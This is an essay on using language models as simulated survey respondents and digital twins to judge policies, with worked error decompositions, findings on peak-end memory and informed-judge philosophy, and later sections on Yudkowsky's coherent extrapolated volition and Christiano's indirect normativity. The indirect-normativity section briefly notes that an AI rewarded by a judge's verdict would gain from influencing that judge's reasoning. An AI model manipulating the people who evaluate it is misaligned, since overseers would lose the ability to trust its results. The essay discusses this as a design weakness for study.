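# Using simulated people to judge policies and futures they never live through

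## What simulated judges are and where their verdicts can go wrong

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a question as a particular person or member of a group would, or to state how a whole population would answer. Researchers call these answers "silicon samples" or synthetic data. Market research firms, political campaigns and policy analysts collect them because they are fast and cheap, and because a model can generate opinions on products no one has bought or laws no one has passed. They then use the pooled answers in place of the public's verdict.

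A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict which words come next in a very large collection of writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Because that writing includes opinion polls, letters to newspapers and arguments on forums, the program can write a plausible reply to a question about fuel tax in the role of a retired farmer. The reply is a prediction of what such a person would say, based on patterns in text and made without consulting a real farmer.

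To get that reply, a researcher first gives the model a persona, a text about the person whose answer the researcher wants. The simplest persona is a line of demographics. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages opinion polls, gives the example of a white man aged 30 to 44, without a college education, who lives in Virginia and makes between 50,000 and 100,000 dollars a year. A richer persona may include interview transcripts and earlier survey answers. If all of this material comes from one real person and the model is asked to answer as that person, the simulated respondent is called a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built their twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Each person took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer them. The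 researchers put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the model's input ahead of the new question, rather than retraining the model for each person.

The persona is followed by a description of the product or policy, and then the question. The model can pick one of the answer options or give a probability for each. Researchers can also skip simulating individuals and ask the model directly what share of a population would choose each answer. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists this shortcut among the standard methods.

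### From many answers to one verdict

Suppose a city plans to close its centre to private cars. An analyst writes 1,000 personas whose ages, incomes and districts match those of the residents. The analyst then gives the model each persona with the same one-page description of the plan and asks whether this resident approves. If 620 answers are "approve", the simulated verdict is 62% approval.

The American polling company Gallup is testing a more elaborate version with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel, starting in autumn 2025. Each new question goes to a bank of agents built from such interviews, and their pooled answers are meant to approximate those of a random sample of people.

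The number of simulated respondents does not mean what sample size means in a poll. When real people are drawn at random, chance error shrinks as the sample grows, and about 1,000 people give a margin of roughly 3 percentage points either way. The same formula gives a margin of 0.4 points for 50,000 simulated respondents. But the extra answers are, in 50+1's words, just "more draws from the same underlying model". They only bring the result closer to the model's own average for those personas, which can be any distance from public opinion.

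### Who uses simulated respondents

Market research is the most developed commercial use of simulated people. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported in July that investors had valued Simile at 2 billion dollars. Its customers survey AI twins of real consumers instead of running conventional market research. The polling company YouGov sells answers from AI twins of its panel members and lets clients check a simulated result with a quick survey of live people. Ipsos, another large research firm, has announced a collaboration with a Stanford laboratory on panels of digital twins. Gallup is more cautious. Marlar and Ritter see a use for simulated answers in testing questionnaires and anticipating how groups might react to something new, but Gallup will not use them for its published population estimates.

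Republican strategists in the United States have used a platform from the company Aaru to build pools of simulated voters, poll them about candidates and test advertisements on them, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Campaign staff load polling data and news stories into another platform, MiroFish, and ask how a future event, such as the end of the Iran war, might change what voters do.

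Policy analysts use simulated judgements too, and one case drew wide criticism. In March 2026 the think tank Heartland Forward (2026) announced that "Americans are united on maternal health" and wrote of a national mandate for reform, based on a poll in which Aaru had simulated every respondent. The results sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), reported 78.8% support for more federal funding, 75.7% for longer Medicaid coverage after birth and 79.2% for paid maternity leave from employers. The press release disclosed the simulation in a note near the end, and the news site Axios at first reported the figures much like those of any other poll. Axios later added an editor's note, according to a New York Times essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht that is quoted in the blog post *what is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026).

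Academic work on policy makes more modest claims. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write scenarios of the near future with and without a given policy, as material for judging how severe and plausible the harms in each seemed. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2026) use a language model to assess how much each policy option would seem to reduce a harm. They combine these assessments with participants' evaluations and experts' cost estimates, then search a very large number of policy combinations for promising ones. They offer the results as a starting point for deliberation.

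### Described verdicts and lived verdicts

Suppose the city with the car-free plan surveys real residents instead of simulated ones. They read the one-page description and say whether they approve. Each answer is a described verdict, which a real person gives on an outcome after reading or hearing about it. If the city asks again two years after the streets close to cars, each answer is a lived verdict, which a person gives while living with an outcome or afterwards.

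People's verdicts on something described to them depend on the description. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,001 real registered voters for Heartland Forward's maternal health project. At first, 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve. After the pollster gave them facts including the national death rate and the share of deaths that are preventable, the figure rose to 86%. Among Republican women, one of the groups that had known least about the issue, it rose by 21 points. Both overall figures reflect real opinions, and a simulation that reproduced one would miss the other by nine points. Anyone who checks a simulated verdict therefore has to show the model and the people the same text.

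In that poll, real voters backed 13 of the 15 proposals by at least 80%, which fits the broad support in Aaru's simulated figures. But the poll and the simulation used different questions, so the poll does not settle whether the simulation was right. A test would need the same wording, answer options and population in both.

A lived verdict needs a date, since residents may say one thing in the first month of roadworks and another in the fifth year. It may also never exist, because if the council rejects the plan, no one will live with a car-free centre in that city. A council needs the lived verdict if it wants to know whether residents will be glad of the plan, but a campaign testing an advertisement needs only the described verdict, because it wants to know what voters will say when they see the advertisement.

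### The two-part error

Let S be the simulated answer, D the described verdict and L the lived verdict, all on the same scale and for the same population. If the aim is to know L, the total error of the simulation is S − L. Subtracting D and adding it back changes nothing, and splits the error in two:

S − L = (S − D) + (D − L)

The simulation error, S − D, is the difference between the model's answer and what real people say about the same description. The experience gap, D − L, is the difference between what people say about a description and what they say about the outcome after living with it. The term covers this difference whatever its cause. The description may have left out the noise of delivery vans at dawn. Residents may have misjudged how much they would miss driving, since people do mispredict their own feelings. They may also have changed their minds about what a city centre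 is for, or the council may have built something other than what it described.

In an example with invented figures, the simulation gives 62% approval for the car-free city, a survey of residents gives 55%, and a second survey two years later gives 70%. The simulation error is +7 points, the experience gap is −15, and the total error is −8. If the analyst corrects the simulation to match the first survey exactly, the total error grows from −8 to −15.

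| Invented case | S | D | L | Simulation error | Experience gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents come to like the plan | 62 | 55 | 70 | +7 | −15 | −8 |
| The same, simulation corrected to the survey | 55 | 55 | 70 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Residents come to dislike the plan | 62 | 55 | 40 | +7 | +15 | +22 |
| The same, simulation corrected to the survey | 55 | 55 | 40 | 0 | +15 | +15 |

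Correcting the simulation error always helps when it has the same sign as the experience gap, because the two add up. If their signs differ, they offset each other, and the correction helps only if the simulation error is more than twice as large as the experience gap. For example, with an experience gap of −15, any simulation error between 0 and +30 leaves the total error closer to zero than a simulation that matched the survey perfectly would.

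This is a poor reason to leave a simulation uncorrected, because the analyst does not know L when the council votes and so cannot know whether the errors cancel. The 7 points came from a quirk of the model unrelated to why residents came to like the plan. On the next policy the quirk might produce −7, and with the same experience gap the total would be −22. If the simulation matches the survey, at least only one error remains, and the analyst can try to estimate its likely size and direction from places that have already adopted a similar policy.

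Simulated judges are often used to choose between options, as in Barnett and Diakopoulos's search, so the order of the options matters more than their level of approval. If people underrate every plan by 15 points before living with it, the order stays the same. It can be wrong if they misjudge some plans more than others. Suppose 60% of residents approve of a new tram line when surveyed beforehand and 58% after using it for two years, while approval of the car-free centre rises from 55% to 70% (these figures are also invented). A simulation that reproduced the first survey exactly would put the tram 5 points ahead, but residents who had lived with both would put it 12 points behind.

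The sum also holds for each person separately. A simulated survey can get the share of supporters exactly right while assigning the support to the wrong people. Chidichimo and colleagues, most of whom work for a synthetic research company, give the example of a proposed data centre, where a correct overall level of support does not show whether the simulation has captured who supports it, why, or what would change their views.

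### What a survey check leaves unmeasured

Nearly all tests of simulated respondents compare their answers with real people's answers to the same questions. Such tests are necessary, and they have found large errors. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of their human counterparts. But when people have only read about the policy in question, the test measures only S − D. YouGov advertises that its surveys of live people give a simulated result "a calculable margin of error". For a question about a future policy, that margin covers what people say about the policy today but not the experience gap, which would remain even if YouGov skipped the simulation and asked all 30 million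 members of its panel.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice in which researchers show that a model matches people on some questions, then rely on it for related questions where they have no human data. It reports that some scholars would extend this practice to past or future attitudes. An analyst can, for example, ask a model to answer as a resident who has had a car-free centre for five years. The answer is meant to estimate what residents would think after living with the change, but it is still simulated, and the model's agreement with this year's survey is no evidence that it is correct. Heartland Forward's results sheet has figures of this kind. Nearly 60% of its respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, and more than 86% of that group support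 policy action. These percentages look like the judgement of people with experience, but the respondents and the experiences they reported were simulated.

Chidichimo and colleagues make a similar distinction for behaviour. In their example, an electricity supplier wants to know whether a cheaper overnight tariff will lead households to charge their cars at night. A synthetic survey might reproduce the average willingness to switch but still exaggerate the effect of the price, so a claim about actual charging must be checked against observed charging. Similarly, a forecast of how residents will judge a car-free centre needs evidence from residents of cities that already have one.

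## Deciding whose verdict to simulate

Before a city council simulates its residents' view of a car-free centre, it must decide which view to simulate. It could simulate what residents would say today after reading a page about the plan, what they would say on an ordinary day two years after the streets closed to cars, or what they would say looking back on those two years as a whole. It could also simulate the view of a resident who knew every relevant fact and made no mistakes in reasoning.

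The answer residents would give today is the described verdict, D in the formula for the two-part error. Their answers on the Tuesday and in retrospect are both lived verdicts, so L can stand for either. An analyst who simulates an all-knowing resident is estimating an informed verdict that no real person will ever give.

### A longer colonoscopy, judged four ways

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the patient's large bowel. It can be painful enough to put people off coming back for further examinations they need. To address this, the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried making the procedure longer in the 1990s. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes their trial of 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing the examination, without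 the patients' knowledge. The added minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many of them it hurt less than the minutes before it.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to make this its standard procedure. A survey of the public would very probably come out against it, because the extra minute looks like needless discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which almost all participants chose a shorter hypothetical painful episode over a longer one. During the added minute, patients would also rather have the tube out. But looking back, patients who had the longer version rated the whole procedure as clearly less bad.

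A fully informed judge would know all this and the medical consequences too. In the trial's full report, published in 2003, patients in the longer group were somewhat more likely to return for a later colonoscopy. The judge might therefore approve the extra minute only for someone who will need regular screening.

A simulation could predict one of these verdicts accurately and still mislead a hospital that wanted a different one. The hospital can check most of the simulated verdicts by surveying the public, asking patients to rate their pain every minute, and asking them again a month later. But it cannot survey a fully informed patient, so the analyst has only arguments about how such a patient would reason. Philosophers disagree about whether such a patient is possible.

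### Decision utility and experienced utility

Modern economists usually infer how much people value an outcome from their choices. Kahneman and colleagues call this decision utility, the weight of an outcome in a decision. In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain themselves, which Kahneman and colleagues call experienced utility.

They illustrate the difference with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he forgets the shock by the next morning, so he does not care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, and no record of his choices would show the difference.

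Economists set experienced utility aside for two reasons: nobody can observe another person's feelings, and rational people who want to feel good will choose accordingly, so their choices already show what feels good to them. Kahneman and colleagues reject both. They point out that the loudness of a noise is as private as pain, yet psychologists have long measured it, because different people's reports rise with the sound's physical intensity in much the same way. The toasters are a counterexample to the second reason, and the experiments below show similar failures in people with normal memories.

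These distinctions affect how an analyst words the question to a simulated respondent:

| Question about the car-free centre | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Would you vote for it? | Decision utility |
| How happy would you be living with it? | Predicted utility (an affective forecast) |
| How do you feel right now? (repeated over many days) | Instant utility, which an analyst can add up into total utility |
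| Looking back, how have the two years been? | Remembered utility |

The first two questions both produce described verdicts, but those verdicts can differ. A resident might expect to enjoy the quiet streets and still vote against the plan because it seems unfair to shopkeepers. A model can therefore predict votes correctly without predicting how happy residents would be.

### How looking back departs from the sum of the moments

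If someone rates every moment of an episode, an analyst needs a rule for combining the ratings. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

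∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the feeling at time t, with zero as neutral, and v is a function that turns the ratings into amounts that can be added. The function v never decreases, and v(0) = 0. Under this rule a pain that lasts twice as long counts twice as much, and the order of good and bad moments makes no difference.

People's memories follow a different rule. In one experiment by Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman, participants watched 16 short film clips, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Participants moved a knob to show how they felt throughout, then rated each film as a whole. The average of their strongest feeling and their feeling near the end predicted these ratings well, a pattern called the peak-end rule, with correlations of 0.77 for pleasant films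 and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After adjusting for that average, the researchers found almost no relation between a film's length and its rating (0.06 and −0.02), which is known as duration neglect. Redelmeier and Kahneman had also found duration neglect in an earlier study of colonoscopy patients in Toronto. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but the correlation between length and patients' overall ratings was only 0.03.

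The two rules conflict in an experiment with cold water. Participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half of them did the longer trial first. They then chose which trial to repeat, and 69% of the 32 chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose it.

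Those 21 participants' pain averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 14. If their pain peaked at 60 seconds, the peak-end score is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. The long trial is therefore better by the peak-end rule, but it must be worse by the integral, because it contains everything in the short trial plus 30 more seconds of pain. Most participants could say correctly how long each trial had lasted, so forgetting does not explain the choice.

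These were short episodes in which people sat still while something happened to them, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. In 2022 Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 independent samples and found strong support for the peak-end rule, but the plain average of the moments predicted overall ratings just as well. Like the peak-end rule, an average doesn't take into account how long the episode lasted. But living in a changed city for two years is very different from enduring 90 seconds of cold water, so it would be rash to predict residents' memories of a policy from its worst week and its last week. A safer conclusion is that residents' answers to a retrospective question may not show how the two years felt as they lived them.

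The decision determines which of the two lived verdicts matters more. A council that needs voters to keep a policy in place should care about what those voters remember, because people act on their memories. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that a benevolent planner would maximise total utility, but only if someone has first made the separate value judgement that feelings are what should count. That total can still include the pleasures of memory, counted as later moments. In their example, the total for a safari in Kenya includes the later evenings of slides and stories.

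Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored basing the economic appraisal of public projects on experienced utility instead of preferences, partly because people systematically mispredict their own experience. Health economists face a similar choice between patients' ratings of an illness and the public's. None of this justifies a planner in overruling people. Kahneman and colleagues say their findings weaken one argument against paternalism, which is that people generally know what is good for them. They consider the value of freedom and the risk of abused power sounder reasons to resist it.

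### A judge with full information

Since choices can rest on ignorance and memories on a few vivid moments, one might instead ask someone who makes neither mistake. In an influential version of this idea, the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Railton gives the example of a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

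The wording matters because the informed Lonnie is advising the real Lonnie, who could use a guidebook or a doctor, as someone with complete knowledge could not. Accounts of this kind are attractive because they correct people's errors without bringing in anyone else's values. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended the wider family, which it calls ideal preference theories, as a promising basis for the goals of very powerful AI systems. An analyst can try a crude version today by telling a language model to vote according to a person's long-term interest.

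Choosing between lives takes much more information than choosing a drink, and the philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that the idea of an informed judge fails for such choices. Suppose someone could become a village fisherman or a trial lawyer. A written report on each life leaves out what it is like to live it, so the judge seems to need the experience. But a judge who lives as a lawyer first will then experience the village as a former lawyer, who sees it quite differently from someone who never left.

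Sobel considered a judge who lives several lives, forgets each one before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. The judge then has an outlook that none of the people who lived those lives shared. The judge might even find the original person's life so limited that death seems better, much as some healthy people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

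Rosati's argument is more about character. What people can appreciate depends on their traits, and a person who is proud, devout or easily bored cannot appreciate every way of life as those who live it do. To do so, the judge would have to lose or change those traits, and it is then unclear why the original person should be guided by the judge's preferences. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a related problem for machines that are supposed to learn what to value for its own sake. Judging one such final value against another seems to require a further standard. A judge who remembers both the fisherman's peace and the lawyer's victories would also seem to need a further standard to compare them.

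The integral from the previous section works only if a rating of 5 means the same in both lives. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this is likely to fail in radically different situations, such as one person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

Defenders can reply by narrowing the task. The council only needs to compare two versions of the same streets, not rank every possible life, and many real people have lived both with and without traffic. They are not fully informed, but they know the two things being compared. Defenders can also accept gaps in the ranking. If no informed judge could compare the fisherman's life with the lawyer's, perhaps neither is better for that person, and the theory can still count the milk as bad. A third option is to replace the single judge with many, one for each life, and let them bargain. No judge then has to hold all the lives in mind, but someone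 still has to choose the rules of the bargaining.

The case for shrinking the task seems strong for most policies that councils and ministries consider, but it is much weaker for distant futures, where the options differ in almost everything. Using language models does not remove the objection to a single judge either, because that objection began with what a written report leaves out. An analyst can easily start a new simulated respondent for each life, with no memory of the others, but each one still works from text about the life.

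### Outcomes that change the person who judges them

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a similar problem for ordinary decisions in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Mathony and Messerli (2022) set out the argument and try to test it in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. Paul's standard example is having a first child. On Paul's view, making such a choice authentically means imagining each future from the inside, judging what it would be like, and picking the one with the highest expected value. This can fail in two ways. Some experiences teach what nothing else can, so a person who has never been a parent cannot imagine being one well enough to value it. Some experiences also change a person's core preferences, so even someone who valued parenthood correctly beforehand might value it differently after becoming a parent. Paul calls an experience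 that does both transformative.

If this is right, people who judge transformative outcomes from descriptions are close to guessing, and a simulated respondent that matched their verdicts perfectly would reproduce those guesses. Paul suggests a different question. Prospective parents can ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, and they can answer without knowing beforehand how the experience will feel. Paul calls the value of this discovery revelatory.

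Mathony and Messerli reasoned that if transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should be especially bad at predicting how happy they will be after them. They sorted the 84 studies in an earlier meta-analysis of affective forecasting by Levine and colleagues into those on transformative experiences and those on other experiences. After removing studies that asked about particular emotions or mixed the two kinds of experience, they had four on transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 on others, with 4,104. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the rest. In a further test, the two averages were equivalent within a margin of 0.24. They conclude that Paul's main claim is mistaken.

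An error of 0.7 standard deviations is sizeable in either group, so the result doesn't show that people forecast transformative experiences well. It does suggest that forecasts of a dramatic life change may need no larger correction than forecasts of an ordinary event, which would help anyone estimating the experience gap. But the evidence is thin. The confidence of the statistical test is based on about 5,000 individual participants, but only four studies represent all transformative experiences, and one unusual study among them could shift the average a lot. The studies also compare average predictions with average reports, usually from different people. Prospective parents as a group might therefore predict the average happiness of parents correctly even if few of them could predict their own.

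Mathony and Messerli discuss other objections, including that happiness may not be what Paul means by the value of an experience, and that forecasters may rely on what they have heard about other people instead of imagining what it would be like to live through the event. They think both can be answered, but admit they lack the data to rule out the second.

Their method also tests only part of the argument. It measures how far predicted happiness is from reported happiness, but it cannot determine whose standards should count if living in a car-free city makes people care less about driving and more about quiet. Residents who have changed in this way may truthfully report that they are happy, while their earlier selves might still regard the change as a loss. With more accurate forecasts, the council could anticipate this, but it would still have to decide whether to defer to the residents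 who vote before the change or to those who live after it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) presents an extreme version of the informed judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The essay starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

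The AI would estimate such volitions for all of humanity, on every kind of question, by predicting what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would model individual minds in as much detail as it needed, working out, for example, what someone's opinion would be after a year of thinking or fifty years of growing up. It would then act where the extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these weighting rules within two days and left both versions in the text. The AI would first use the result to find out what, if anything, people would want in place of this procedure.

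The proposal requires less of any single judge than Railton's account does, because billions of people would each grow along their own path and nobody would have to hold every life in mind. Sobel's worry about order remains, since the same person might reach different views by different routes. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to leave options open where spread is high, which amounts to accepting gaps in the ranking.

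Rosati asks why Fred should listen to someone so unlike himself, and Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem, which he calls distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated self after an explanation. At medium distance, he would first need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would therefore let distant selves forbid things more easily than they command them. If our remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill anyone's life with them. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the damage from the problem without solving it.

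Petersen's demand for a further standard also has a reply. Defining wisdom as what people would call wise if they were wiser is circular, so Yudkowsky proposes asking what they would call wise if they knew more and thought faster, and then continuing from that answer. Knowledge and speed are easier to define than wisdom, although two people could still learn the same facts and disagree.

Yudkowsky and Paul start from a similar observation about changes in what people value but reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants the AI to anticipate moral growth, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Here the described verdict is worse than the lived one, and a perfect simulation of the opinions of 1800 would produce a verdict against that future. Yet Yudkowsky also considers appointing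 a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI went ahead. That person would give a described verdict on a distant future, with the same handicap as the Americans of 1800.

A model detailed enough to predict a person accurately might itself be a conscious person, whom it could be wrong to create and switch off. Yudkowsky accepts that ruling out such models may limit how well the AI can predict individuals. He hopes populations will be easier to predict, so that the AI might, for example, be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would agree to a proposal. But he also worries that leaving out conscious detail could systematically bias the results, and averaging over billions of simulated people would not remove a bias they all share.

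### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for goals that specify a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of listing values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out to define such a goal precisely. He uses recordings of how one person responds to various inputs to pick out a mathematical model of that person, roughly the simplest one that fits the recordings. The definition then places the modelled person in an imaginary setting where they can work through the hard philosophy with a computer of practically unlimited power and as much time as they like. The AI's goal is whatever they finally settle on. Nobody has to run this procedure, because the AI acts on its best estimate of the result.

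Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the speaker would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should choose the action with the highest expected U.

Christiano gives the judging to one person with enormous resources, whereas Yudkowsky spreads it over humanity. That person could use the computer to send copies of themselves through simulated lives as a fisherman and as a lawyer, turning Sobel's thought experiment into something like a research programme. Someone would still have to combine the copies' reports. And after what might be thousands of years of reflection, the judge could be as different from the person in the recordings as anyone Rosati had in mind. The definition doesn't require the judge to consult other people, although a decent judge presumably would.

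Christiano does not think the proposal adequately solves the problem of controlling AI. He describes it as the first precise goal he knows of that meets a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause terrible consequences. The objections from incomparable lives matter much less by that standard, because a judge who cannot rank the fisherman's life against the lawyer's can still see that both are better than a world of constant pain.

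A more serious weakness is that an AI whose goal is whatever the judge decides would do best with a judge who is easily satisfied, so the definition has to keep the AI from influencing the judge's reasoning. Another is that the definition depends on a model fitted to a person's recorded behaviour in familiar conditions, which must then predict how that person would behave in conditions no human has ever been in.

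## Building the simulated people and asking them

To simulate a city's residents, an analyst has a language model and whatever those residents have already told someone. The information a persona contains about the person usually matters more than how cleverly the analyst words the instructions.

The fullest comparison of methods comes from a Stanford-led project, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,052 American adults. Each gave a two-hour interview, answered surveys and played games for real money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The first simulations used the model GPT-4o. In a November 2026 revision, the team used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and varied the information they gave it about each person. The main test measured how often the model picked the same answer as the real person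 on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| What the model knew about the person | Same answer as the person | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the most common answer) | 59.3% | – |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.13 cents |
| A paragraph of self-description | 59.7% | 0.13 cents |
| Earlier survey answers | 69.3% | 1.24 cents |
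| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.29 cents |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.78 cents |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | – |
| The real people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 11.6 cents |

The simulation costs cover what the company running the model charges, but not the cost of collecting the information.

### Demographic personas

Park and colleagues' demographic persona is a first-person description of someone's ideology, party, race, gender and age. An analyst can build such personas from census tables for almost any population, without interviewing anyone or handling private data.

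In this test, though, using the five facts scored barely one percentage point higher than giving everyone the most common answer. On two of the questions, how happy people were and national spending on roads, the model gave all 1,052 people the same answer.

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. They gave the model seven demographic facts about each person, and its answers bunched around the average. It also got too many financial knowledge questions right and answered "don't know" too rarely.

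### Interview transcripts

An analyst can build a richer persona by putting a whole interview into the prompt. Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer that spoke with participants, following a script by sociologists that covered life stories, neighbourhoods, work, health, money and politics. The interviewer asked 99 scripted questions and about 80 follow-ups, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

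By the researchers' count, the transcript contains the answer to about one survey question in ten. For another four in ten, it gives the model something to reason from. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

Participants received 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. The second round cost 11.6 cents per answer, so the same money would buy about 500 answers from real people. An interview is therefore worth its cost only if the analyst reuses it for many questions. Park and colleagues add that it has to cover a subject relevant to those questions. An interview about fashion, for example, would be a poor basis for questions about exercise.

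A shorter interview might do nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the match fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But random deletion leaves a little of every topic, so this result may not apply to a real 24-minute interview unless it covers all those topics just as briefly.

### Earlier survey answers

An analyst can also describe a person by listing their answers to earlier questions. In Park and colleagues' test, this worked as well overall as the interview. Survey answers helped more with attitudes, and interviews helped more with people's circumstances and well-being, so using both worked better than using either alone.

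The 69.3% for survey answers probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers removed the question they were asking from the persona but left in closely related ones. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, the persona included that person's view of sex between teenagers. A council asking about a new policy will rarely have answers to such a closely related question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which personas contain only answers from before 2023 and the model must predict answers from 2023 onwards.

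This method is attractive mainly because the answers it needs often exist already. Most published twins rely on data collected for the purpose, but *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that market research firms hold hundreds of answers per person from repeated surveys. Garzón and colleagues took about 175 answers per person from an existing European survey of ageing. Their simulations were more varied than the ones based on demographics and made more of the mistakes that real people make, though still too few.

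Long personas cost more to process, and the evidence on shortening them is mixed. Park and colleagues lost less than a point by reducing interviews to bullet points. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as their full 128,000 characters of survey answers. But *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites an earlier test on the same people in which a summary did worse than the full record.

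### Fine-tuning on survey data

Unlike the methods so far, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, here on real people's survey answers, to predict such answers better. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and raised its match from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the table.

That result is of little use for a new policy, because the training data included about 840 other participants' answers to each question the model had to predict. A council would first have to survey residents about the car-free centre to make predictions this way. A conventional statistical program without a language model reached 72.6% with similar training data.

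Fine-tuning on other surveys would be more useful. Garzón and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Suh and colleagues used this method to reduce the gap between models and people by up to 46%, with gains that carried over to surveys outside the training data. But fine-tuning doesn't always help. Twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, performed worse than twins built on the general-purpose GPT-4.1.

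### Asking directly for the shares

The cheapest method is to skip the personas and ask the model what percentage of the population would give each answer. This takes one prompt instead of a thousand and costs perhaps a fraction of a cent.

Asking the model directly for the percentage who support a policy can also avoid exaggerating a majority. Suppose 60% of every group in the city supports the car-free plan. If the model gives each persona the most likely answer for its group, all 1,000 personas will support the plan. A model asked directly for the percentage could answer 60%.

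The drawback is that nobody can check the answer person by person. The analyst also has to ask about each group separately to learn who supports the plan.

A related method starts from population statistics and has the model invent a whole set of respondents. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with older models, which often failed to produce data in the required format.

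### What "85% as accurate" means

People describe the interview-based simulations in Park and colleagues' 2024 version as 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, the best-known figure in this field. The simulations picked the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time two weeks later. The 85% comes from dividing the first number by the second.

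Dividing makes sense because no simulation could match people every time if they change their answers within two weeks, and it would be unfair to count all of those misses against the model. But the ratio makes the simulations look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer would already score 59.3 / 79.5 = 0.75 by the figures in the table.

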